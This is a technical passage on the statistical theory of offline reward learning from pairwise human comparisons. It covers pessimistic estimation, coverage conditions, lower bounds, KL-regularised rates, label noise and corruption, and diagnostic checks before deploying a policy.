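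The published theorem has C where its proof ends with 2C. The factor of 2 is necessary if the rule and the bound use the same f. For example, if v is the baseline's average feature vector, the baseline's lower bound is 0. If the best policy's estimated reward is just below its penalty, its lower bound is negative, so the rule keeps the baseline. If that estimate is also too low by the full f·cov(π*), the best policy's true reward is almost 2f·cov(π*), and keeping the baseline loses all of it.

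### Only the target needs coverage

The proof needs no assumption about how well the data cover π̂ or any other policy except π*. The bound for the greedy policy also depends on how well the data cover that policy, because the same argument bounds its loss by f times the length of the difference between its average features and those of π*. In the four-action problem, that bound never shrinks.

The proof also never uses the fact that π* is optimal. On the event that the ellipsoid contains θ*, the inequality R(π) − R(π̂) ≤ 2f·cov(π) holds for every policy π at once, so

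SubOpt(π̂) ≤ min over π of [SubOpt(π) + 2f·cov(π)].

For example, let 2f = 0.095 and suppose the best policy has a coefficient of 3.16. Using that policy as the target gives a bound of 0.095 × 3.16 = 0.30. If another policy is 0.05 worse but has a coefficient of 1.05, the bound falls to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. This smaller bound holds even if the developer doesn't know that the second policy exists.

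Much of the offline literature measures coverage by a ratio instead. For each prompt, the ratio is the prompt's frequency divided by the share of the data that contains the best response to it. The single-policy concentrability C* is the largest of these ratios. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* gives an example in which C* is misleading. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, and the best response makes up a millionth of the data for one prompt and a hundredth for each of the others. C* is 10,000, and the usual guarantee is about 1,000/√n, ignoring logarithms. A guarantee that averages over prompts gives about 20/√n, because the poorly covered prompt accounts for only 1% of the expected reward.

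In problems with several steps, data that cover the optimal policy are not always enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem where the data cover the optimal policy well and the learner knows that Q*, the value of each action when all later actions are optimal, is one of four functions. One opening action leads to a state where the data contain the best action, and the other leads to a state where they never do. The opening rewards differ by only Δ, so the number of samples needed to tell the two actions apart grows with the smaller of 1/Δ² and the square root of the number of states. Theorem 3.2 avoids this difficulty because each θ in the ellipsoid gives the expected reward of every policy, while Q* gives only the value of acting optimally.

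### From the bound to a number of comparisons

Setting 2f·cov(π) equal to an acceptable loss ε, with λ = 0, and solving for n gives

n = 4C²·(d + log(1/δ))·cov(π)² / (γ²ε²).

Halving the acceptable loss quadruples the number of comparisons, and so does doubling the coverage coefficient.

In the earlier dataset, 90% of the comparisons vary only accuracy and 10% vary only verbosity, each by one unit. Suppose no reward gap exceeds 1, so 1/γ = 5.1, and let δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. A target one unit more accurate than v has a coefficient of 1/√0.9 = 1.05, and a target one unit less verbose has a coefficient of 1/√0.1 = 3.16. The last row of the table assumes that only one comparison in a thousand varies verbosity. The last column replaces f with √(24/n), the textbook large-sample radius for nearly even comparisons.

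| Target relative to v | Share of relevant comparisons | Coverage coefficient | n with C = 1 | n with C = √8 | n with textbook radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate | 90% | 1.05 | 57,000 | 460,000 | 11,000 |
| less verbose | 10% | 3.16 | 520,000 | 4.1 million | 96,000 |
| less verbose | 0.1% | 31.6 | 52 million | 410 million | 9.6 million |

With C = 1, each row needs the same number of comparisons in the relevant direction, about 52,000. The totals differ because most of the other labels go to a direction that the target doesn't depend on. A developer who can plan the dataset should therefore use labels to measure the differences between the baseline and the policies that might replace it.

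The formula doesn't apply if the target depends on a direction that the data never cover. If z is the length of x_π's component in such directions, the bound is at least 2CBz for every n and λ. For C ≥ 1, this is no better than the bound that follows from θ̂ and θ* both lying in Θ_B.

### What a developer can compute

A developer can't compute the coefficient of the best policy, because which policy is best depends on the unknown θ*. But the coefficient of any given candidate policy depends only on features, so a developer can compute it before collecting any labels, for instance to check whether a planned dataset could justify switching to that candidate.

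After training, a developer can also bound the loss of π̂ relative to a list of candidates. It is at most the largest value, over candidates π, of

θ̂·(x_π − x_π̂) + f·‖x_π − x_π̂‖_(M⁻¹).

This bound can be calculated without knowing the best policy, but it has to allow for every candidate that the data have not ruled out. In the four-action problem with 10,000 comparisons, v = 0 and the rare label correct, the rule picks the best action, action 4. Theorem 3.2 bounds its loss by 0.10, but calculating that number requires knowing that action 4 is best. Even with the length limit on θ, the bound that the developer can calculate is about 1.4, because one label does not rule out the possibility that action 1 is much better than action 4. The theorem therefore describes the problems in which the rule does well, but is little help in recognising one of them.

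### The matching lower bound

Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues shows that no other rule could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. It considers all problems in which the best policy's coverage coefficient, with v = 0, is at most some number Λ. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², every rule has a suboptimality of at least

c·Λ·√(d/n)

on some problem in this class, where c is a constant. The upper bound also grows like Λ√(d/n) if we treat γ and δ as fixed.

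The proof constructs d/3 equally common prompts with three responses each. The first response has zero features and is the reference in every comparison. The second, the common response, has its own feature and appears in most of the prompt's comparisons. The third, the rare response, also has its own feature but appears in only a share 2/Λ² of them. For each prompt separately, the rare response is either better or worse than the common one by Δ = Λ√(d/(3n)). This gives 2^(d/3) possible problems, and a rule has to determine which of the two responses is better for every prompt from that prompt's few relevant comparisons.

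With d = 300, Λ = 4 and a million comparisons, each of the 100 prompts has 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,250 involve the rare response. The standard error of that response's estimated reward is about 2/√1250 = 0.057. Δ is 0.04, so the two possible rewards are 0.08 apart, or 1.4 standard errors, and even the best test is wrong for about 24% of the prompts. The average loss is 0.24 × 0.04, or about 0.01. A larger Δ would increase the loss from each mistake but make mistakes rarer, and 0.04 is close to the value that maximizes the average loss.

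The published proof has two small gaps. First, each prompt has a third feature that no response uses, so Σ_D has no inverse, although the class requires one. Dropping the unused features fixes this, as in the four-action problem. Second, the proof includes the claim that every θ in the construction has length at most 1 and the assumption that Δ < 1/(6d), which requires n > 12d³Λ². In this example, that is about 5 billion comparisons, far more than the theorem's condition implies. But the rest of the argument does not need the limit on length. Allowing B = 2 is enough here, and in general the stated range of n is correct if B may grow like √d.

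### What "minimax optimal" leaves out

Based on these two theorems, Zhu and colleagues call pessimistic MLE minimax-optimal up to constant factors, but the constants are very large. In the example above, with B = 2, L = 1 and C = √8, the upper bound is about 22 and the lower bound is about 0.01. No policy in that problem can have suboptimality above 0.09, so the upper bound is vacuous there.

Much of the difference comes from 1/γ, which is 57 here. The lower bound contains no γ, because all the reward gaps in its construction are small and the sigmoid is steepest near zero. It therefore can't show that the upper bound needs the factor 1/γ. Jiang and Xie warn against reporting only how a bound depends on the target accuracy and treating every other quantity as a constant. Their example is a policy evaluation method that needs exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. The same caution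 applies here, because 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

A worst-case rate also describes only the hardest problem for each n. In the construction, the gap Δ between the two competing responses shrinks as n grows, so the choice never becomes easy. In a fixed problem, the gap stays the same, so mistakes eventually become very rare as n grows.

### Errors that fall exponentially

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study the same linear Bradley–Terry setting for a fixed problem instance. Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), calculates the win rate for each pair of responses that people compared, clips it to the range that bounded rewards allow, and converts it to log-odds, which estimate the pair's reward gap. To estimate the gap between any two responses, it writes their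 feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared pairs' feature differences and adds up the log-odds with the same weights. Many sets of weights are usually possible, so it uses the one that minimises a proxy for the variance. It then picks the response that beats every other one according to these estimates, with no penalty for uncertainty.

Chen and Tan measure the difficulty of a problem by

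H = max over prompts and non-best responses of (variance proxy)/(reward gap)².

The minimum variance proxy for two responses equals the squared length of their feature difference under Σ_D⁻¹, so H uses the same measure of coverage as Theorem 3.2. For large enough n, the expected loss of RL-LOW is at most exp(−n/(C_up·H)), where C_up depends only on the bound on rewards.

Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.5, and their feature difference has squared length 10, as it would if 10% of the comparisons were between them. Then H = 10/0.5² = 40. With 1,000 nearly even comparisons, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2, so its sign is wrong 0.6% of the time and the expected loss is 0.003. With 4,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.1 and the expected loss is about 0.00000014. A bound proportional to 1/√n only halves when the number of comparisons rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

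Chen and Tan also prove that the exponent has the right order. For any problem in which one wrong response is clearly the hardest to rule out, there is another problem, at most eight times as hard by the measure H, such that no algorithm can do much better than RL-LOW on both. These results are consistent with Theorem 3.10, because H grows in proportion to n in that theorem's construction, so n/H stays constant.

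The coverage requirement is much stronger than the one in Theorem 3.2. Every difference between two responses to the same prompt must be a combination of recorded differences. If the data violate this condition, Chen and Tan show that no algorithm's loss can go to zero on every problem consistent with the data's design. Even when the condition holds, H is a maximum over all wrong responses, so one bad response with little data can make the bound useless. The four-action dataset meets the condition, but the single comparison between the two groups makes H at least n, so the exponential bound is never small. RL-LOW would choose the wrong group in 27% of datasets, as the greedy policy does.

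Chen and Tan say they did not derive an exponential bound for pessimistic MLE because δ would have to shrink like exp(−n/H), and H is unknown. This limits the published guarantee, but the rule itself can still converge exponentially. If δ, the problem and each comparison's share of the data stay fixed as n grows, and the data cover every direction, the penalties shrink like 1/√n and eventually become far smaller than the smallest reward gap. The rule then errs only if θ̂ is off by at least some fixed amount. Lemma 3.1 holds for any error probability, whatever δ the rule used to set f, so applying it with an exponentially shrinking probability bounds the chance of an estimation error that large.

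With full coverage, then, pessimism and greed both converge quickly, and they differ mainly when some responses have little data.

### Whether worst-case rates favour pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether pessimism is the right response even then. They consider a bandit with k options and n_i observed scores for option i. Each rule in their family picks the option with the highest value of

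(average score) + α/√n_i.

A sufficiently negative α gives the pessimistic rule, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours options with little data. All of these rules provably have nearly the same worst-case loss, of order 1/√(smallest n_i), provided that |α| is not too large.

This is consistent with the four-action result, where pessimism succeeds and the greedy rule fails, because the two results take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the sample sizes and allow any option to be the best, including the one with the least data, so no rule can guarantee much. Zhu and colleagues include only problems where the data cover the best policy. This restriction helps a rule biased towards well-covered policies, so the minimax result is a reason to use pessimism only if the restriction is realistic.

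The assumption that the comparison data covers good responses is sometimes plausible for language models. If the existing model already gives good responses fairly often and the comparisons come from that model, good responses will be well represented. The assumption is less plausible when developers use RLHF to teach a behaviour that the existing model rarely shows.

Xiao and colleagues also compare upper bounds on the loss of the three rules. The bound for pessimism is small whenever some good option has plenty of data, while the bound for optimism is small only if all the options worse than some good one have plenty of data. The pessimistic condition is easier to meet. If m of k options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one sample each, the pessimistic bound is smaller with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is 1/2 when one of two options has unlimited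 data and 99.6% when five of ten do. In their simulations, too, pessimism quickly became the best rule on nearly all problems as the number of options grew. These results favour pessimism when data fall on options at random, but real preference data come from models that already produce some responses more often than others.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be close to the best possible on every problem. Suppose the estimated difference between two options has a standard error of 0.2 and the true difference is 0.4. The greedy rule errs 2.3% of the time, whichever option is better. A rule that gives option 1 a head start of 0.2 errs 0.13% of the time if option 1 is better and 16% of the time if option 2 is. No single rule can match this one when option 1 is better and also match the rule that gives option 2 the same head start when option 2 is better. For any rule, the ratio of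 its loss to the best possible loss grows without limit on some problem as the data grow.

Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that singles out pessimism. It is the loss divided by the error one would make in estimating the best option's reward if told which option was best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is within a factor of order √log n of the best possible, where n is the total number of samples, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. Theorem 3.2 has the same form, since 2f·cov(π*) is twice the uncertainty about the best policy's reward. Xiao and colleagues call this a characterisation of pessimism, which seems fair. But a developer who cares about total reward has no obvious reason to treat a large loss as less serious because the best option's reward was hard to estimate.

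The case for the greedy choice is stronger if the developer has a reliable prior distribution over reward functions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces (2026)* shows that picking the response with the highest expected reward given the data minimises the loss averaged over the prior and over datasets. No penalty can reduce this average loss further, because the greedy response already has the highest expected reward for each dataset.

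If the original four-action problem and the version in which action 1 is best are equally likely, the pessimistic rule with v = 0 and the textbook radius loses 0.5 on average for large n. The greedy policy loses about 0.27, because using one noisy label is still better than ignoring it. But the Bayesian argument applies to the average reward under the posterior distribution, which the MLE only approximates, and the approximation is worst for responses with little data. Under that argument, a loss against the baseline also weighs the same as a missed gain. A developer who must not make a deployed model worse may reasonably accept a lower average reward in return for the baseline guarantee.

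### Changing the shape of the confidence set

Even among pessimistic rules, the ellipsoid isn't always the best choice. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* considers linear rewards with observed scores and rescales the parameters by Σ_D^(1/2), so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball. It then replaces the ball with sets of other shapes, including a box that limits the error in each rescaled coordinate separately. Write y for the best policy's average features multiplied by Σ_D^(−1/2). Up to logarithms and constants, the guarantees are

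- ellipsoid: √(d/n) × (length of y)
- box: √(1/n) × (sum of the absolute entries of y).

The sum of the absolute entries of a d-dimensional vector is at most √d times its Euclidean length, so the box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors. If d = 100 and the only nonzero entry of y is 3, the ellipsoid gives 30/√n and the box gives 3/√n, so the box needs one hundredth as many samples for the same guarantee. If y has 100 entries of 0.3, both give 30/√n.

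The paper constructs a problem where, with probability at least 1/4, the ellipsoid's rule loses about √d times as much as the box's guarantee allows, so the box's advantage is not just due to a looser proof for the ellipsoid. Only one direction is hard in that problem, but the ellipsoid limits the total error over all directions, so it allows the whole error to fall in the hard one. The ellipsoid is still minimax-optimal for the class of problems defined by the length of y, but the box is nearly optimal for that class and for several smaller ones.

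The box has a drawback for language models. Rotating the features can change the sum of absolute entries by up to a factor of √d, while the length stays the same. In a simulation with 100 features, the sum was far below √d times the length when the true weight vector lay along one of the axes, and about equal to it after a random rotation. Optimising over all rotations does not help, because it produces the ellipsoid again. The features in a language model's last layer have no obviously correct axes, so a developer would need other evidence that the best policy depends on only a few features.

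Comparisons would also require a new confidence set. Jun and colleagues' bound for logistic models is a natural starting point. It holds for only one direction at a time, but a box-shaped confidence set needs only d directions, which the features alone determine. The bound's burn-in condition would still apply.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Several recent papers prove that the loss can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the objective includes a KL penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits (2025)* was the first to prove this for the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_0), when the data cover only the best policy. The number of samples needed to reach a loss of ε is then proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier results needed either coverage of all policies or a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The new proof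 uses pessimism. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the number of samples must also grow in proportion to the single-policy concentrability.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar rate for the forward penalty, KL(π_0‖π), which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the new model's.

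The faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalised objective. For the usual KL penalty of strength η, the best policy π*_η is a Gibbs policy, and the loss of any other policy π is exactly η times the average of KL(π‖π*_η). Suppose π*_η gives each of two responses half the time, and the estimated reward gap between them is off by e. The fitted policy's log-odds are then off by e/η, and for small errors its loss is about

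e²/(8η).

With η = 1, an error of 0.2 causes a loss of 0.005, and an error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.00125. Since the loss scales with e² and e shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n. Without the penalty, the policy puts all its probability on one response, so a small error near a tie can reverse the choice and cause a loss of up to e.

The two rates apply to different losses, so they don't conflict. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization (2026)*, for example, defines suboptimality by the penalised objective, so the loss is relative to π*_η. Because the penalty keeps π*_η close to π_0, its expected reward can be below the maximum by as much as η·log(1/p), where p is the probability that π_0 gives the best response. If p is 1%, η must be at most 0.1/4.6, or about 0.022, to guarantee that this gap is no more than 0.1.

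If we want the true reward, without the penalty, to be within ε of the maximum, η must shrink in proportion to ε. The fast rate then needs about 1/(ηε) samples, which is again proportional to 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that the slow rate returns for forward KL when the penalty is weak, as it does for the usual penalty.

A KL penalty also reduces the need for pessimism, by an amount that depends on its strength. The guarantees in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* depend on the factor e^(R/η), which limits how far the penalised optimum can raise a response's probability. With a reward range R of 1 and η = 1, this factor is 2.7, so data from π_0 are guaranteed to cover the optimum well. With η = 0.1 it is 22,000, and this guarantee of coverage is nearly worthless. The optimum's actual concentrability may be far smaller than this worst case, and a pessimistic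 rule can benefit from that without needing data that cover every other policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* identifies penalties for which neither pessimism nor coverage of the best policy is necessary. These are f-divergences (measures of the difference between two distributions) whose defining function f is strongly convex, which excludes the usual KL penalty.

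## When the assumptions fail and how to notice

The performance guarantee depends on the ellipsoid containing θ*. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that the same bound on the loss holds for any estimator with a valid radius. Missing features, a wrong choice model, and corrupted or dependent labels can therefore all void the guarantee by making the ellipsoid exclude θ*. Wrong assumptions about the prompts, or about what the labels measure, can void it even when the ellipsoid contains θ*.

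### Features that leave something out

The proof of Lemma 3.1 assumes that each label equals its probability under θ* plus noise with mean zero. If people care about something that φ omits, no θ makes this true. The MLE then converges to the θ whose predicted win rates best match the real ones on average, and the ellipsoid shrinks around that θ.

Suppose people value accuracy at 1 per unit and verbosity at −0.5 per unit, but φ contains only verbosity. In every recorded pair, one response is one unit more verbose than the other. In 80% of pairs, the more verbose response is also one unit more accurate, so its true reward is 0.5 higher and it wins 62% of the time. In the other 20%, the two responses are equally accurate, so the more verbose one has a true reward 0.5 lower and wins 38% of the time. Overall, the more verbose response wins 57% of comparisons, and the fitted verbosity weight converges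 to 0.30.

A policy could pad the baseline's answers, adding one unit of verbosity but no accuracy. The table uses an ordinary 95% interval for one weight, with the estimate assumed to equal its limit of 0.30.

| Comparisons | Penalty | Lower bound for padding | True change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.50 |

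With 100 comparisons the rule keeps the baseline, but beyond about 180 it switches to the padded answers, and more data only raises the lower bound. The penalty can't prevent this because it measures only sampling error.

The usual checks of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem. The model's average log loss on new labels is 0.682, only slightly worse than the 0.663 of the correct two-feature model, and a coin flip scores 0.693. The predicted win rate of 57% also matches the overall win rate. The error appears only when the developer measures accuracy on a sample of pairs and finds win rates of 62% and 38% where the model predicts 57% for both.

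Another symptom is that the fitted weights depend on which pairs people compared. If a second batch reversed the 80% and 20% shares, the weight fitted to it would converge to −0.30. With 1,000 comparisons in each batch, the intervals would be 0.30 ± 0.13 and −0.30 ± 0.13, so they can't both contain θ*.

### Labels that do not follow Bradley–Terry

Some departures from the model do little harm. If people choose more erratically than Bradley–Terry assumes, so that every reward gap is divided by the same constant, the fit returns θ* divided by that constant. The ranking of policies doesn't change, although a KL penalty of fixed strength has more influence. Thurstone's model replaces the sigmoid with the normal distribution function, but after rescaling the two curves differ by only about one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues leave open the formal treatment of other choice models and of features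 that change during training.

Random mistakes are more harmful because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels flip at random, a true reward gap of 4 produces the same win rate as a gap of 2.05 would without flips, and a gap of 1 produces the same win rate as a gap of 0.78. Suppose one policy gains one unit of a feature with weight 4, and another gains three units of a feature with weight 1. The first policy is better, with a gain of 4 against 3. But if each comparison in the data differs by one unit of a single feature, the estimated gains are 2.05 for the first policy and 2.33 for the second, so the ranking is reversed.

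A developer who knows the probability that a label is flipped can correct for this by using the probability of each label after flipping in the likelihood. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that this version of the MLE achieves a near-optimal rate. Flips still reduce the effective sample size. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) derives the reduction for a pessimistic method. If each label stays unflipped with probability α, the effective sample size falls from n to (2α − 1)²n. With 10% flips, 10,000 labels are equivalent to 6,400. Both papers study labels that a privacy mechanism flips on purpose, with a known probability. For careless labellers, a developer would have to estimate that probability, perhaps from pairs with an obvious answer.

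No correction of this kind helps if preferences are cyclic. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 70% of the time, the fit gives all three responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. Comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair would reveal the mismatch.

### Labellers who disagree

Using a single θ* also assumes that everyone shares the same reward. Suppose response a's reward is 2 higher than response b's for 60% of labellers and 4 lower for the other 40%. The average gap is −0.4, which favours b. But a wins 88% of comparisons in the larger group and 2% in the smaller, or 54% overall, so the fitted gap is 0.14 in favour of a. A label records only which response someone preferred, so very strong preferences hardly count for more than moderate ones. More labels will shrink the ellipsoid around the estimate that gives 0.14. Whether −0.4 is the better target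 depends on how the developer wants to weigh the two groups, which can't be determined from comparisons.

Disagreement also makes the labels dependent, because one person's taste affects all of that person's answers. Suppose 100 people each judge 100 pairs that differ along the same feature, and any two labels from one person have a correlation of 0.05 after subtracting the model's prediction. By the standard formula for clustered surveys, the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval would contain the population's weight only about 58% of the time. A developer can get a realistic radius by refitting the model many times on random samples of labellers, keeping each labeller's labels together, instead of sampling labels individually.

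### Comparisons as constraints

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid assuming a model of how people choose. They keep every reward that is consistent with the data, rather than looking for the one that makes the labels most probable.

One approach starts from demonstrations by an expert. A policy's expected total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so finding the best policy is a linear program. The conditions for the expert's behaviour to be optimal are linear in the reward, so the plausible rewards form a polyhedron. Each human comparison adds further linear constraints.

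Kim and colleagues prove that, given N demonstrations with adequate coverage, the expert is within about √(|S||A|/N) of optimal under every reward in their estimated set. For comparison data, they prove a guarantee about how well the estimated reward generalizes to unseen pairs of trajectories. They also construct an example in which the MLE fails but their method finds the best policy.

Constraints carry little information about the size of a gap, which is a drawback for pessimism. In the simplest version for linear rewards, each record imposes the constraint θ·z_i ≥ 0, where z_i is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. Setting θ = 0 satisfies every constraint, so no policy's worst-case gain over the baseline can be positive. By Farkas' lemma, the worst case is zero when x_π is a combination of the z_i with non-negative weights. This version can therefore certify that a policy is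 no worse than the baseline, but it can't rank the policies that pass. Kim and colleagues treat the zero reward as a degenerate solution. They can avoid it by choosing the reward with the largest gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random, but this requires demonstrations.

Noisy labels are another difficulty. If 100 people judge the same pair and split 73 to 27, the strict constraints force the two rewards to be equal. A practical version has to tolerate some violations, and the developer must decide how many. The approach is attractive when labels are reliable but the link between reward and win rate is unknown. When labels are noisy and the Bradley–Terry model is roughly correct, it seems likely to waste information, because the 73% win rate indicates the size of the reward gap.

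### Corrupted labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change a fraction ε of the records, including their features. It replaces the MLE with a trimmed version, which fits θ to the fraction 1 − ε of records that θ explains best. The fitting algorithm alternates between dropping the records that are least probable under the current θ and refitting θ to the rest.

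Trimming distorts clean data too. Suppose every record compares the same two responses, and one has a reward higher by 2. That response loses 12% of honest comparisons, and trimming 5% of the records removes only these losses. It then loses about 7% of the remaining comparisons, which implies a reward gap of 2.5 instead of 2.

When the data don't cover every direction, Mandal and colleagues build a confidence set around the trimmed estimate and choose a policy by its worst reward in the set. The set contains each θ whose average log-likelihood is within

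ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) log(HN/δ)

of the estimate's, where N is the number of comparisons and H the number of steps. The first term doesn't shrink with more data. With one step, two features and 1% corruption, it is 0.085. In the omitted-feature example, the correct model's log-likelihood was only 0.030 better than a coin flip's, so a set of this size would include θ = 0 and the method could never justify leaving the baseline.

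The guaranteed loss depends on coverage. If the data cover every direction, it is proportional to ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which approaches ε for very small ε. Under two weaker coverage conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove rates of √ε and ε^(1/4). At 1% corruption (ε = 0.01), the three expressions are 0.086, 0.10 and 0.32, before factors for dimension and coverage, so the first has almost no advantage over the second at this realistic level of corruption. Zhou and colleagues said in 2025 that the results were either suboptimal or had gaps in their proofs. The rates here come from a later version, dated July 2026.

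Weng and colleagues use a squared-error fit and obtain a loss proportional to α, instead of √α, against a weaker attacker who replaces each label independently with probability α. They also show that no estimator can remove the α term, however much data it has. Corruption adds roughly α/γ to the ellipsoid's radius, which is 0.10 if no reward gap exceeds 1 and α is 2%. The earlier target that was one unit less verbose than the baseline had a coverage coefficient of 3.16, so its penalty could never fall below about 0.32. With two features, sampling error drops below the corruption error at around 12,500 comparisons, after which cleaner labels help more than additional ones.

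Even a small fraction of corrupted labels can do harm if they are in a poorly covered direction. In the four-action problem, an attacker who changes one label out of n can decide which group the greedy policy picks. Mandal and colleagues' strongest guarantee excludes this case because it requires coverage of every direction to be at least five times ε. A developer can test for this sensitivity by deleting the records with the greatest influence on θ̂ and checking whether the chosen policy changes.

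These remedies also depend on the linear model. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several interacting agents, with a √ε rate under partial coverage. They keep rewards linear partly because they know of no corruption-robust MLE beyond generalized linear models.

### Comparisons chosen after seeing earlier labels

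Lemma 3.1 does not cover pairs chosen in the light of earlier labels, because Σ_D then depends on the noise.

Ordinary confidence intervals can fail when a developer uses the results to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose two responses are equally good, and the developer collects comparisons between them in up to ten equal batches, stopping as soon as the ordinary 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. The interval will exclude zero at some point about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. The final dataset looks the same as one whose size was fixed in advance, so the developer can find the problem only from records of how the comparisons were collected.

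Weng and colleagues' error bounds, like Lee and colleagues' confidence set, remain valid when earlier labels influence the choice of pairs. If the records include the round of each comparison, refitting the model separately for each round is a useful further check. A large change in θ̂ between rounds suggests that the features or the labellers changed, in addition to the choice of pairs.

### Different prompts at deployment

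Lemma 3.1 does not use the prompt distribution, because it takes the compared pairs as given. In the policy step, however, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm averages features over a prompt distribution q, and Theorem 3.2 requires q to equal the distribution ρ on which the policy will run.

The average penalty is sensitive to the mix of prompts. In the earlier two-prompt example, the new policy had a lower bound of 0.14 because uncertainty about verbosity cancelled between two equally common prompts. If prompt 1 instead makes up 80% of requests, the average feature change becomes (0.8, 0.6). The estimated gain rises to 0.54, but the penalty rises to 0.62, so the lower bound falls to −0.08 and the policy may be worse than the baseline.

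If the prompt distribution has shifted, the developer can recompute x_π and v on a sample of current prompts and rerun the policy step, without collecting new labels. The per-response rule with a separate v(s) for each prompt is safer, because its guarantee covers every prompt and so still holds when their frequencies change. Neither remedy works if φ omits something that matters more for the new prompts than for the old ones, because θ* then changes.

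### Labels that judge long-run value

When labellers judge an action by its long-run value, the ellipsoid bounds Q*, which assumes optimal choices after that action, and not the value of the policy. Suppose action b earns 0.6 immediately, while action a leads to a state with two continuations, worth 1 and 0. We can infer from the comparisons that Q* for a is at least 0.9, but not which continuation is better. A policy that takes a and then the worse continuation earns 0, far below the 0.9 that was supposed to be a lower bound on its value.

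If the developer knows how actions change the state, a standard identity offers a partial substitute for the missing lower bound. A policy's loss is the expected sum, over the states that it visits, of the shortfall in Q* from its choice there. The ellipsoid bounds the shortfall in state s by

max over a of [ θ̂·(φ(s,a) − φ(s,π(s))) + f·‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,π(s))‖_(M⁻¹) ].

In the example, the unknown continuation would add at least 1 to this bound, so the developer would see the danger. The bound is small only if the data cover every competing action in the states that the policy visits, which is a much stronger requirement than covering the best policy.

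### Checks before deployment

An analyst can examine the eigenvalues of Σ_D before collecting any labels. Multiplying an eigenvalue by n gives the equivalent number of unit-length comparisons along its direction. In the four-action dataset these numbers are n − 1 and 1, so the data barely cover the second direction. With two features and the textbook radius, the penalty on a one-unit change along a direction falls to a gap g once that direction has the equivalent of 24/g² comparisons, or 96 for a gap of 0.5. A small eigenvalue matters only if some candidate policy moves along its direction. If λ is larger than most of the eigenvalues, the penalties depend mainly on λ rather than the data.

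The developer next compares the difference in estimated reward between the two leading policies with the uncertainty in that difference, f·‖x_1 − x_2‖_(M⁻¹). If the uncertainty is larger, the data are not enough to tell which policy is better, and the choice may depend on v. The developer can check this by running the rule with several reasonable values of v.

When the method returns the baseline, it helps to know the largest radius at which it would still choose another policy. For a single policy, this critical radius is θ̂·x_π / ‖x_π‖_(M⁻¹). In the earlier dataset of 100 comparisons, the policy with an estimated gain of 1 had a length of 1.33, so its critical radius is 0.75. The textbook radius of 0.49 would allow the change, but the radius of 2.1 from Lemma 3.1 (with B = 2, recorded differences of length 1 and C = 1) would not. The outcome therefore depends on how conservative the radius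 is, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the policy is bad.

Held-out likelihood tests the fit on labels that were not used in fitting. If the predicted probabilities are right, the average log loss should be close to its expected value under those probabilities, and a clearly higher loss indicates overconfidence. But the omitted-feature example passes this test, so the developer should repeat it separately by labeller, data source and properties outside φ. Held-out pairs also come from the same distribution as the training pairs. In the four-action problem, nearly all of them compare actions 1 and 2, so a low loss provides no evidence about the choice between the groups.

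Simulation can test whether the ellipsoid is the right size. The developer keeps the recorded pairs, generates new labels from the Bradley–Terry model with θ̂ as the truth, refits, and counts how often the new estimate lands within f of θ̂. A thousand repetitions are enough to estimate a coverage of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. If coverage is 100% and the largest error is a tenth of f, the radius is probably far too cautious. Coverage can vary with θ, so the developer should repeat the simulation with other plausible values.

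These simulations assume that the model is correct. In the omitted-feature example, they would show coverage near 95%, but with 10,000 real comparisons the interval almost never contains the true weight of −0.5. Adding flipped labels, differences between labellers or an extra hidden feature to the simulated data gives a better idea of how much error the chosen radius can cover.

### Choosing further comparisons

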